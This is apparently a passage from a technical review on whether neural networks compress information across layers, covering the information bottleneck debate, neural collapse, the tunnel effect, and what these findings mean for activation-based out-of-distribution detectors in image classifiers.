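With a small weight, the activations stay near zero and occupy few bins. A weight of 1 spreads them almost evenly. At a weight of 10, 87% of the inputs land in the two outermost bins, and the estimate falls towards one bit, the sign of the input. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a tanh unit's binned information first rises and then falls. In exact arithmetic, though, tanh is invertible, so $x$ can be recovered at all of these weights. On a computer, some information is actually lost, because 32-bit numbers can't represent very small differences between outputs near ±1. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero at any weight, and the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate only rises.

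Saxe and colleagues also disputed the link between compression and generalization. They trained linear networks, which have no activation function, so mutual information can be calculated exactly if a fixed amount of noise is assumed. None of these networks compressed, yet some generalized well and others overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30% of the original data did compress but still overfitted. They also trained tanh networks with updates computed from the whole training set, which removes the randomness from the updates. These networks compressed much as before, so that randomness can't be the main cause of compression.

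### The charge of faulty estimation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in 2017, while Saxe and colleagues' paper was still under public review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Another group then applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found both phases.

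*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022), gives the original side's fullest answer. It objects that Saxe and colleagues used one range of bins throughout training, set by the largest activation in any layer at any epoch. A layer with small activations fills only a few of those bins, and it fills more if its activations later grow. Its estimated information can then rise because of the change in scale, which could hide a real loss of information.

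Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, tested estimators that adapt to the activations. They found compression in networks without saturating units, so saturation isn't required. The amount of compression varied a lot between random initializations and grew considerably when they penalized large weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. These results partly support both sides, but they weaken the case for a general law that networks compress during training, since the same architecture may or may not compress depending on its initial weights.

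### Why the quantity is so hard to measure

The estimators disagreed partly because the mutual information they were estimating is typically infinite for an ordinary network, if its inputs vary continuously and it adds no noise. The input then fixes the activation to infinitely many digits, and each further digit can reveal a little more about the input. In the formula $I(X;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid X)$, the last term is minus infinity for a continuous activation that is fixed in this way. This is true both before and after training, so the mutual information cannot show a compression phase.

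The information is finite when computed over a finite set of $N$ inputs, but if every input produces a different activation, it is exactly $\log_2 N$, which is again constant. The 2019 version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* gives this problem more prominence and reports a direct check. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins as fine as machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, with both tanh and ReLU. The estimate dropped only in the smallest layers closest to the output, near the very end of training, once tanh had saturated beyond machine precision. In language models, Nikolaou and colleagues' collision tests similarly found no two prompts with the same activation.

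Coarse bins produce an estimate that changes during training because they treat different activations as the same. Activations of 0.94 and 0.99 share the outermost of 30 bins, though 300 bins would separate them. Lorenzen and colleagues retrained the original networks and measured them with 30, 100 and 256 bins, and the estimated information rose with the number of bins. The spacing of the bins matters just as much. When Saxe and colleagues placed them more densely near −1 and 1, where tanh is flat, the compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network.

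A binned estimate can change even when the network's behavior does not. In a linear network, dividing the weights into a layer by ten and multiplying the weights out of it by ten leaves every output the same, but the layer's activations shrink and fall into fewer bins. Binned estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, under which a layer's real activations cannot hold more information about the label than those of an earlier layer. When Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins on a ReLU network, some later layers appeared to hold more of this information than earlier ones. This can happen because each layer receives the previous layer's actual activations, not their bin numbers.

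### Compression as clustering

A binned estimate measures how tightly activations cluster, and it falls as they crowd together. According to Shwartz-Ziv's account, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues studied networks with random noise in their activations in 2019, which makes the mutual information finite, and developed a rigorous estimator for it. They observed compression on the original task and on MNIST, including with ReLU and linear units, and traced it to the clustering of activations from inputs of the same class. Two activations are hard to tell apart when the distance between them is smaller than the noise, so tighter clusters carry less information about which input produced each activation. They also proved that binning the activations of an ordinary, noise-free network measures this clustering.

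On this reading, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed activations clustering in their network and wrongly called it compression, since the inputs had not necessarily become indistinguishable. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents the same interpretation. Lorenzen and colleagues object that a noisy network differs fundamentally from a deterministic one, so information loss measured in the first doesn't carry over directly to the second.

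Bernhard Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), tabulated the conflicting experiments. In Lorenzen and colleagues' summary of that table, six studies had found a compression phase, six had not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv coauthored one of the six that found none, a study of infinitely wide networks. Geiger explained the disagreement by arguing that most information plane plots show the geometry of the activations, because of how the estimators work.

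### Exact calculation in quantized networks

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to choose bins by training networks that round every activation to one of at most 256 values (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer. Because each network computes with the rounded values, they could calculate the information exactly. They used the same 4,096 inputs and layer widths as the original experiment, and trained 50 networks with each activation function.

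The output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier hidden layers kept an almost constant amount of information. With ReLU, no hidden layer showed a compression phase. The original finding was therefore not just an artifact of binning, and the results also supported Saxe and colleagues' counterexample.

Lorenzen and colleagues found small compression phases in a ReLU network with very narrow layers. They trained it on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, and it reached an accuracy of only about 90%. Networks with wider layers passed 95%, and their measured information stayed at its maximum throughout training. With ordinary 32-bit activations, even the narrow network lost almost no information between layers. If this carries over to larger models, late hidden layers with hundreds or thousands of units should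 rarely map different inputs to identical activations.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) question some of these figures. An estimate of mutual information based on $N$ samples cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, so a layer with too many possible states reaches that ceiling regardless of the true value. Eight units with 256 values each have about $10^{19}$ possible states, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would take around $10^{35}$ samples. The criticism applies to MNIST, where the images are a sample of all possible handwritten digits, but it applies less to the original task because the 4,096 patterns are the entire set of inputs. Even on MNIST, an estimate at the ceiling means that no two sampled images shared an activation. This is useful for a monitor, but it reveals little about the true mutual information.

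### New measurements and where the dispute stands

Nothnagel and Geiger made their own measurements on networks small enough to measure reliably. In these networks, each unit in the fully connected hidden layers outputs only 0 or 1, and 10,000 test images are enough to measure layers of up to about ten units. They trained 375 networks on four datasets and recorded how far each layer's information about the input had fallen from its peak by the end of training. It had fallen by at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments.

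The details differ from the 2017 account, however. In the plotted examples, the information was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. In one small architecture, the later layers compressed less than the earlier ones. Compression also wasn't consistently associated with higher or lower accuracy. Among MNIST networks of one design, those with more compressed last hidden layers were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.76 between compression and accuracy), while in a design with a narrow middle layer, trained on pictures of clothing, the correlation was −0.86. A layer can lose information because it has dropped irrelevant detail, or because the network has failed to learn the task.

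Others have given up measuring mutual information in large networks. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) instead measured how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their main decoder is linear, so this measures usable information. A convolutional layer processes its input in small patches, and they recorded the share of the variance in these patches that the decoder recovered. Among layers that combine neighboring positions, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, in seven of the nine networks.

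Much of the apparent loss in late layers comes from the architecture. Spiridonov and colleagues divided the number of dimensions that the patches actually occupy by the number of channels in the layer's output, and this ratio predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Decoders recovered almost everything from layers with enough channels, even late in the network. Compared with random weights, training raised recoverability in some architectures and lowered it in others. The measure also overstates the loss for a monitor that reads a whole layer, because neighboring patches overlap and information missing from the output at one position may survive at the next. Better decoders recovered more, so the figures are lower bounds on what can be recovered.

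*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the compression in tanh networks was not a genuine information effect, and rebuilds information bottleneck theory around synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have in combination. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the evidence on the compression phase as inconsistent, and attributes this to the sensitivity of the estimators.

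The two-phase claim does not hold in general. Networks can learn and generalize without a separate compression phase, and such a phase can occur without random updates. Compression occurs most reliably in output layers and in networks with very narrow, saturating or coarsely rounded layers. Penalties on large weights tend to strengthen it. In wide ReLU layers, the evidence suggests that representations cluster but lose little information.

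### Consequences for monitors

Even if Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had been right about every network, a monitor on a late layer would have less information about the input but might not need what was lost. $I(X;T)$ counts all details of normal inputs together, so a fall in it doesn't show which details have gone. In the earlier example of a noisy layer, detection stayed almost perfect after most of the information about a detail had gone. A fall in a binned estimate is even weaker evidence that a monitor has lost a signal it needs, because the monitor can read the unbinned activation. Binning is a fair model of the monitor only if the monitor is also imprecise, for example because it stores activations at 4 bits or because its threshold is too crude to separate 0.94 from 0.99.

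Saxe and colleagues' result doesn't guarantee that monitors keep the signals they need either. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 that determined the label and 70 that were irrelevant. The hidden layer's total information about the input did not fall during training. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning to use the other 30. A monitor that depended on one of the 70 would therefore have lost signal, even though the network never compressed by the usual measure. The calculation again assumed noise of a fixed size, so the fall means that the irrelevant inputs came to contribute less to the activation relative to that noise. A precise enough readout might still have recovered them.

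Both sides found compression in output layers, as did Lorenzen and colleagues with both activation functions. This is a reason to monitor hidden activations as well as logits or probabilities, which is consistent with Badea and colleagues' chest X-ray trials. It is not a reason to avoid the penultimate layer, where the results depended on the activation function and the width.

If compression mostly means clustering, a monitor's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on where those inputs land, which none of these experiments measured. For example, one of Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks classified MNIST digits with 96.8% accuracy, and its last hidden layer of ten units could produce 1,024 patterns. By the end of training, the layer held only slightly more than $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, which suggests that nearly all digits produced one of about ten patterns, one for each class.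 A monitor could easily detect an unfamiliar image that produced any of the other thousand or so patterns, but it could not use this layer to distinguish an ordinary 7 from an unfamiliar image that produced the usual pattern for a 7.

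## Measurements of collapse across the layers of image classifiers

Full-size classifiers also compress each class, much as the binary network turned nearly all handwritten digits into about ten patterns, one per class. Late in training, the activations of each class gather around a single point, and these points spread out evenly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured this in three types of network on seven image datasets and named it neural collapse. Later studies also found it in earlier layers, and found that late layers are often worse than middle ones for sorting images of new classes.

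### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues kept training each network long after it could classify almost all its training images correctly. In this terminal phase, the training error stays near zero while the training loss continues to fall.

Write $h_{i,c}$ for the penultimate activation of training image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the mean activation of that class, and $\mu_G$ for the mean over all $C$ classes. Two covariance matrices describe the spread within the classes and the spread between their means:

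$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

The first property is that the within-class spread vanishes ($\Sigma_W\to 0$), so all training images of a class end up with nearly the same activation. The second is that the class means become equally distant from $\mu_G$ and form equal angles around it:

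$$\cos\angle(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G)\to-\frac{1}{C-1}\quad\text{for } c\neq c'$$

This is the widest angle that $C$ vectors can all keep from one another, and mathematicians call the arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. The third property is that the output layer's weights for each class, $w_c$, come to point in the same direction as $\mu_c-\mu_G$. The fourth is that the network's decision reduces to picking the nearest class mean:

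$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h+b_c)\to\arg\min_c\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$$

With three classes, say cats, dogs and trucks, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120°. The class means sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centered on $\mu_G$. Every training image of a cat lands almost exactly on the cat corner, the output weights for "cat" point from the center to that corner, and the network predicts the class whose corner is closest. The triangle lies in a plane, even if the layer has hundreds of dimensions. The corners are all equally far apart, so their positions don't reflect that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. With ten classes, the means occupy nine dimensions and the angle is about 96°.

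To track the first property, Papyan and colleagues computed

$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse, inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions that separate the class means and is zero along all others. The measure therefore leaves out any within-class spread in those other directions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 penultimate entries and only nine directions that separate the means, so this number could reach zero while activations still varied in the other 503. A monitor could use that variation even though the classifier ignores it. Other researchers have used measures that count every direction, and these also fall steeply in many networks.

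### Test images and unfamiliar images

Papyan and colleagues measured the first three properties only on training images. They checked the fourth on test images, where the network's answer came to match the nearest class mean almost always. This check identifies the class mean closest to a new image but doesn't measure the distance between them.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured collapse by dividing the average squared distance of activations from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. In every combination of network and dataset they tried, the test images failed to collapse, and in some combinations even the training images kept a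 noticeable spread. A monitor receives only new inputs, so its clusters are looser than measurements on training data suggest. It also needs a threshold set on images that the network did not train on, or ordinary inputs may look too far from their class means.

Hui and colleagues also explain what would be lost if test images collapsed fully. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and every image in a group produces the same activation. A classifier using those activations could only guess among the five classes in each group, so its accuracy on the original ten could not exceed 20%. This would be information loss in the sense used earlier, not only tighter clustering. Test images do not collapse completely in real networks, so their activations retain more information than this.

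Much less is known about where OOD images land. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) measured the angle between each class mean and the average activation of a whole OOD dataset. Earlier work had linked neural collapse to a right angle between the two, which would put the OOD average away from every class, but the paper found that the angle rarely becomes exactly 90 degrees. An average also doesn't show how individual images spread out, and a monitor has to judge images one at a time.

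### How far back collapse reaches

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for all four properties at every layer. They counted a layer as collapsed when within-class spread made up less than about a fifth of the total:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)}<0.2$$

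This condition is much weaker than the original. If the corners of the triangle are at distance 1 from its center and images typically lie 0.5 from their own corner, the share is 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%, which meets the threshold. At a typical distance of 0.1, the share would be about 1%.

Rangamani and colleagues found that in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on four small-image datasets, every layer after a certain point stayed below the threshold. Choosing the nearest class mean in these layers gave roughly the same answers as the full network. They also trained ten-layer networks on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, after fixing the weights of some layers to the symmetric arrangement. Fixing layers 7 to 10, which normally collapse, did not reduce accuracy, so these layers evidently had little left to learn about the task. Fixing earlier layers as well did reduce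 accuracy.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that nearly all the reduction in within-class spread happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening through the last layer. If this holds generally, moving a monitor back by only a layer or two will give it clusters about as tight as before. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, however, training did not clearly reduce within-class spread at any depth. Parker and colleagues used only training images and left open whether the pattern holds on new ones.

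Their results also suggest that more layers are redundant on easier tasks. Choosing the nearest class mean matched the network's answers on training images well before the last layer for MNIST and photographs of house numbers, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) connected this compression to performance on other datasets. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs (plain stacks of mostly convolutional layers) and ResNets (which have skip connections) to classify small images. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the same classes.

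Probe accuracy rose through the early layers and then nearly stopped rising. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. They place the boundary where a probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter version:

| Network | Training data | Boundary at 95% | Boundary at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
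| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |

In VGG-19, well over half the layers add almost nothing to the accuracy of a linear probe. The ResNet result on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the choice of threshold, which moves the boundary by nine layers.

Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression inside the tunnel using numerical rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy. They computed the covariance matrix of a layer's activations and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. Each singular value is the variance along one direction, so the count excludes directions whose standard deviation is below about 3% of the largest.

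Numerical rank can fall without any loss of information. In the earlier example of cats and dogs photographed by day and night, the animal number has a variance of 100 and the light number a variance of 1, so the rank is 2. Shrinking the light number a hundredfold lowers the rank to 1, but a monitor could still recover the light number.

In the VGG and fully connected networks, numerical rank fell in the tunnel to about the number of classes. The clusters for each class also tightened and their centers moved apart, as in neural collapse. However, the rank of VGG-19's deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 updates, whereas Papyan and colleagues described changes that continue after the training error reaches zero. ResNets kept a higher rank, and in ResNet-34 it spiked at layer 29 before falling again.

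The tunnel is not idle. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset its weights to their values from before training, the network's performance dropped sharply.

### Probes for new classes

Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes on classes absent from the network's training data, such as ten CIFAR-100 classes for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy rose through the extractor and fell through the tunnel, roughly as numerical rank did, and was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel. The same happened with several other datasets. The fall was smallest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the late layers mainly lost detail that would separate classes absent from training.

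Their 2025 follow-up measures the normalized drop in probe accuracy on new data from the best layer to the last. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, the drop was 64% in VGG-19 and 29% in ResNet-18. For ResNets trained on the full ImageNet dataset, it was only 5%. The ResNet-18 had its 29% drop even though it had no tunnel by the paper's criterion, which requires a probe to reach 99% of the final accuracy. The layer where familiar classes become easy to read is therefore a poor guide to where the network starts to lose detail about new ones.

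In another experiment from 2023, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which made it forget much of the first task. A new linear classifier trained on the extractor's output recovered 74.4% accuracy on the first five classes, but only 56.1% when that output first passed through the tunnel.

### What makes the tunnel stronger or weaker

The original study used only small images, 32 by 32 pixels, and at most a hundred classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how widely the original study's conclusions hold. They trained 64 networks, including vision transformers, mostly on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes. They tested each network on eight other datasets.

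Harun and colleagues measured the tunnel by its effect on new data. If $a_m$ is the accuracy of the best layer's probe on a new dataset and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the penultimate layer, the share retained is

$$r=100\times\frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

A network with no tunnel retains 100%. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average, the paper's criterion for a strong tunnel, and four retained at least 95%. Results from a 17-layer VGG variant trained on small images support this choice of measure. The probe for familiar classes reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets had been falling since layer 9.

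The number of training classes affected the retained share most. To separate this effect from that of the amount of data, Harun and colleagues held the training set at 10,000 images and divided it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images per class had a relatively small effect. A likely reason is that a network that must distinguish more classes has to keep more features, some of which also distinguish new classes.

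Augmentation, which here meant random crops and horizontal flips of the training images, came second. Several design choices mattered as well:

| Comparison | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Without and with augmentation | 64% and 78% |
| VGG variants with 11 and 17 layers | 89% and 69% |
| VGG variants with and without early downsampling | 65% and 84% |

Image resolution affected this measure less than the paper's conclusions might suggest. Going from 32 to 64 pixels made a negligible difference to the share retained, and going to 224 pixels made a small one. Higher resolution did much more to raise a separate score, which multiplies above-chance accuracy on familiar data by above-chance accuracy on new data. Higher-resolution images seem to improve the features throughout the network more than they change the proportion lost at the end.

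Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used models pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset. Most had no tunnel and the two ResNet-50 models had weak ones, whereas every network they trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. They conclude that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data, until it can fill the whole network. This finding limits what the VGG-19 results imply for a monitor on a large modern classifier, but the training data for a factory inspection model with five classes and a fixed camera may be closer to CIFAR than to ImageNet.

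Harun and colleagues failed to replicate one of the original findings when they repeated the two-task experiment with a ResNet-18 on the ImageNet subset. The tunnel helped instead of hurting. With small images, a new classifier recovered 51.4% accuracy on the first task through the tunnel and 45.6% without it. With higher-resolution images, it recovered 57.2% and 52.5%. The tunnel layers in this network had learned something specific to the first task, so it can be wrong to treat everything after the boundary as only compression.

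*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best depth for a probe in a pretrained transformer moves earlier as the new data become less like the pretraining data. This is consistent with the original study's findings on the choice of layer.

### Sorting new classes and noticing them

A falling probe curve shows that less information about new classes is usable, though the information may still be present. It does not show that a monitor would fail to notice the new images, because the probes measure OOD generalization, not OOD detection.

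The triangle of cats, dogs and trucks shows that a network can lose one of these abilities and keep the other. Suppose the corners are at distance 1 from the center and familiar images typically lie 0.1 from their own corner. If the network maps all images of foxes and wolves to the center, a probe cannot distinguish the two animals, so OOD generalization has failed. But each of these images is ten times as far from the nearest corner as a familiar image typically is, so a simple distance score flags them all.

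Now suppose the foxes land on the cat corner and the wolves on the dog corner. A probe separates foxes from wolves almost perfectly, but a monitor reading this layer cannot distinguish a fox from a cat. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would favor this one, even though it is useless for detection.

Numerical rank has a similar limitation, because Masarczyk and colleagues computed it for a layer's activations as a group, not to locate individual unfamiliar inputs. If normal images barely vary along most directions, an unfamiliar image that differs even slightly along one of them may stand out, but one that differs only along the directions that separate the classes may not. In their 2025 paper, Masarczyk and colleagues report that networks with stronger OOD generalization tended to be worse at OOD detection, the opposite of what one would expect if compression harmed both.

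The tunnel results apply more directly to monitors that must recognize something specific than to those that only detect new inputs. A probe that must identify a type of object, or a defect that the classifier's labels ignore, has much the same task as the probes in these studies, and in a network with few classes it may well do better at a middle layer. Evidence about monitors that only detect new inputs has to come from measuring detection itself.

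## Experiments that increase or reduce collapse and measure detection

Several research groups have made a classifier's activations cluster more or less tightly and then measured how well a detector recognized unfamiliar images. Tighter clustering improved detection in some experiments and worsened it in others. The result seems to depend more on which detector is used and how the unfamiliar images differ from the training data than on tightness itself.

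### Normalizing activations during training

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made a one-line change to two ResNets so that they scale the penultimate activation $z$ to length one before it enters the output layer. The output layer can then separate the classes only by direction, which speeds up neural collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, Papyan and colleagues' measure of within-class spread was 2.69 without the change and 0.17 with it.

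As a detector, Haas and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped density to each class's activations and flagged images in regions of low density. They trained 15 ResNet-18s from different random starts for each setting and reported the mean AUROC:

| OOD images | 60 epochs, not normalized | 60 epochs, normalized | 350 epochs, not normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.915 |
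| CIFAR-100 | 0.824 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.841 | 0.904 | 0.894 |

On house numbers, the weakest of the 15 networks rose from 0.848 to 0.924, a larger gain than the average network's. ResNet-50 improved on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet but not on house numbers, where training for 350 epochs without normalization gave the best mean.

Normalization changes more than the tightness of the clusters, so Haas and colleagues also trained networks directly for collapse. They took the 15 ResNet-18s without normalization at epoch 50 and replaced the usual loss with a sum of collapse measures. After two epochs, the AUROC on house numbers had risen by an average of 0.038, compared with 0.008 in networks that kept the usual loss. But after about five epochs, nearly all the networks trained for collapse were getting worse.

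Normal training showed a similar limit. Over all 350 epochs, AUROC rose as the angles between class means became more equal (correlation magnitude 0.89), but the two were uncorrelated between epochs 150 and 350.

Later papers cite this study for opposite conclusions. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that collapse harms detection and that normalization partly repairs the damage. The original results fully support neither conclusion, since a short push towards collapse improved detection and a longer one worsened it. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) returned to their earlier suggestion in a follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, and wrote that "the connection is not clear".

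### What normalization does to the length of an activation

In the follow-up study, Haas and colleagues explain how normalization could tighten the classes and still leave more signal for a monitor to use. Neural collapse pushes the class means to equal distances from their center. They argue that a network achieves this partly by producing activations of similar length for any input. In a ResNet-18 trained without normalization, CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and noise all gave activations of about the same average length.

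With normalization, the output layer never receives the length, so the loss no longer pushes lengths to be equal. Stretching $z$ leaves the loss unchanged, which means that the gradient has no component along $z$:

$$\left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z},\,z\right\rangle=0$$

An update along this gradient therefore moves the activation perpendicular to its current direction, which makes it longer by Pythagoras' theorem. For example, a perpendicular step of 2 lengthens an activation from 10 to $\sqrt{104}\approx 10.2$. Haas and colleagues confirmed that the images whose activations changed most during training ended up with the longest activations. They suggest that features common to many images receive the most consistent updates, which would make length a sign of familiarity.

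They then used activation length before normalization as the only detection score, flagging inputs with short activations. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalization during training raised the detector's AUROC from 0.778 to 0.974 on house numbers and from 0.810 to 0.887 on CIFAR-100. For a network trained on German traffic signs, the detector was no better than chance without normalization, but with it reached an AUROC of 0.956 on house numbers and 0.936 on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, however, normalization lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.635 to 0.620.

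A monitor can itself discard the signal in the length of activation vectors by normalizing them. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024) also normalized activations during training, then scored the same ResNet-18 with normalized and with raw activations. FPR95 was 50.4% with normalized activations and 9.0% with raw ones on house numbers, and 60.8% and 45.3% on CIFAR-100. In networks trained in the usual way, however, Müller and Hein found that scaling vectors to length one improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance. A monitor's designers therefore need to know how the network was trained before they decide whether to discard length.

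*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two kinds of feature collapse in networks trained with normalized logits instead of normalized activations. To counter the collapse, the paper adds a loss term based on distances between features, which improved detection with a wide range of scores.

### One network with a loose layer and a tight layer

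Harun and colleagues (2025) give the most direct case that collapse helps detection. They measured collapse and performance at various layers of a 17-layer VGG trained on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Across four out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, layers with more collapse tended to be better at OOD detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at OOD generalization (−0.60). But layers also differ in other ways, such as how much processing the input has already had, so these correlations can't show that collapse caused the difference.

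Harun and colleagues then built networks with a separate layer for each purpose. The encoder, an ordinary image network, produces loosely clustered activations for transfer to new tasks. Its output passes through a projector, two added layers meant to tighten the clusters for detection, and then to the output layer.

To keep the encoder's activations apart, they reward entropy. The entropy of a continuous activation falls towards minus infinity as each class shrinks to a point, so a loss that rewards entropy makes complete collapse infinitely costly. They estimate it from the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbor in a batch of $N$ images, after scaling every activation to length one ($\bar z$):

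$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert$$

An activation adds 2.3 to the sum if its nearest neighbor is 0.1 away, and 6.9 if its nearest neighbor is 0.001 away. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus 0.05 times this penalty.

The projector's weights stay fixed throughout training, in the symmetric arrangement that class means approach under neural collapse. For a layer of width $D$, the basic form of the matrix is

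$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}}\left(I-\frac1D\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)$$

Multiplying a vector by this matrix subtracts the average entry from each entry and rescales the result. This removes only the average, so the matrix itself erases very little information. The projector also scales its output to length one, as Haas and colleagues' networks do.

The next table compares these networks with ordinary ones, using averages over eight OOD datasets. Transfer error is the share of new images that a probe assigns to the wrong new class. FPR95 is computed from the energy score. Lower spread means tighter classes.

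| Network and layer | Within-class spread | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
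| Small vision transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| Small vision transformer, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In each modified network, the tighter layer was better at detection and worse at transfer. Accuracy on familiar classes fell by less than one percentage point. Detection was still poor, since even the best layer classified 65% of the OOD images as normal.

Tightness doesn't explain the differences between networks, though. The ordinary VGG had tighter classes than the modified VGG's encoder but detected fewer OOD images. The transformer's projector had slightly looser classes than the ordinary transformer and detected more. When the VGG's projector had one layer instead of two, the within-class spread was almost the same (0.38 instead of 0.39), but FPR95 rose from 65.1% to 87.4%.

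Other experiments in the study fit the idea that collapse helps detection. A trainable projector produced looser classes than the fixed one, and its FPR95 was 74.0%. Removing the scaling to unit length also loosened the classes and raised FPR95 to 68.9%.

Much of the improvement in transfer came from replacing batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the batch, with a method that treats each image separately. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalization in the VGG encoder, the transfer error was 52.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 49.5%, so the entropy penalty alone was evidently not enough to improve transfer.

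### A penalty that tightens the clusters

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that tightening the class clusters reduced detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each activation towards a center for its class. The detector combined activations from the network's second and fourth stages, scaled the result to length one and computed a Mahalanobis distance. A small calibration network then merged this distance with the similarity to the closest class mean and the entropy of the class probabilities.

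| OOD images | AUROC with CenterLoss | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.9163 | 0.9372 |
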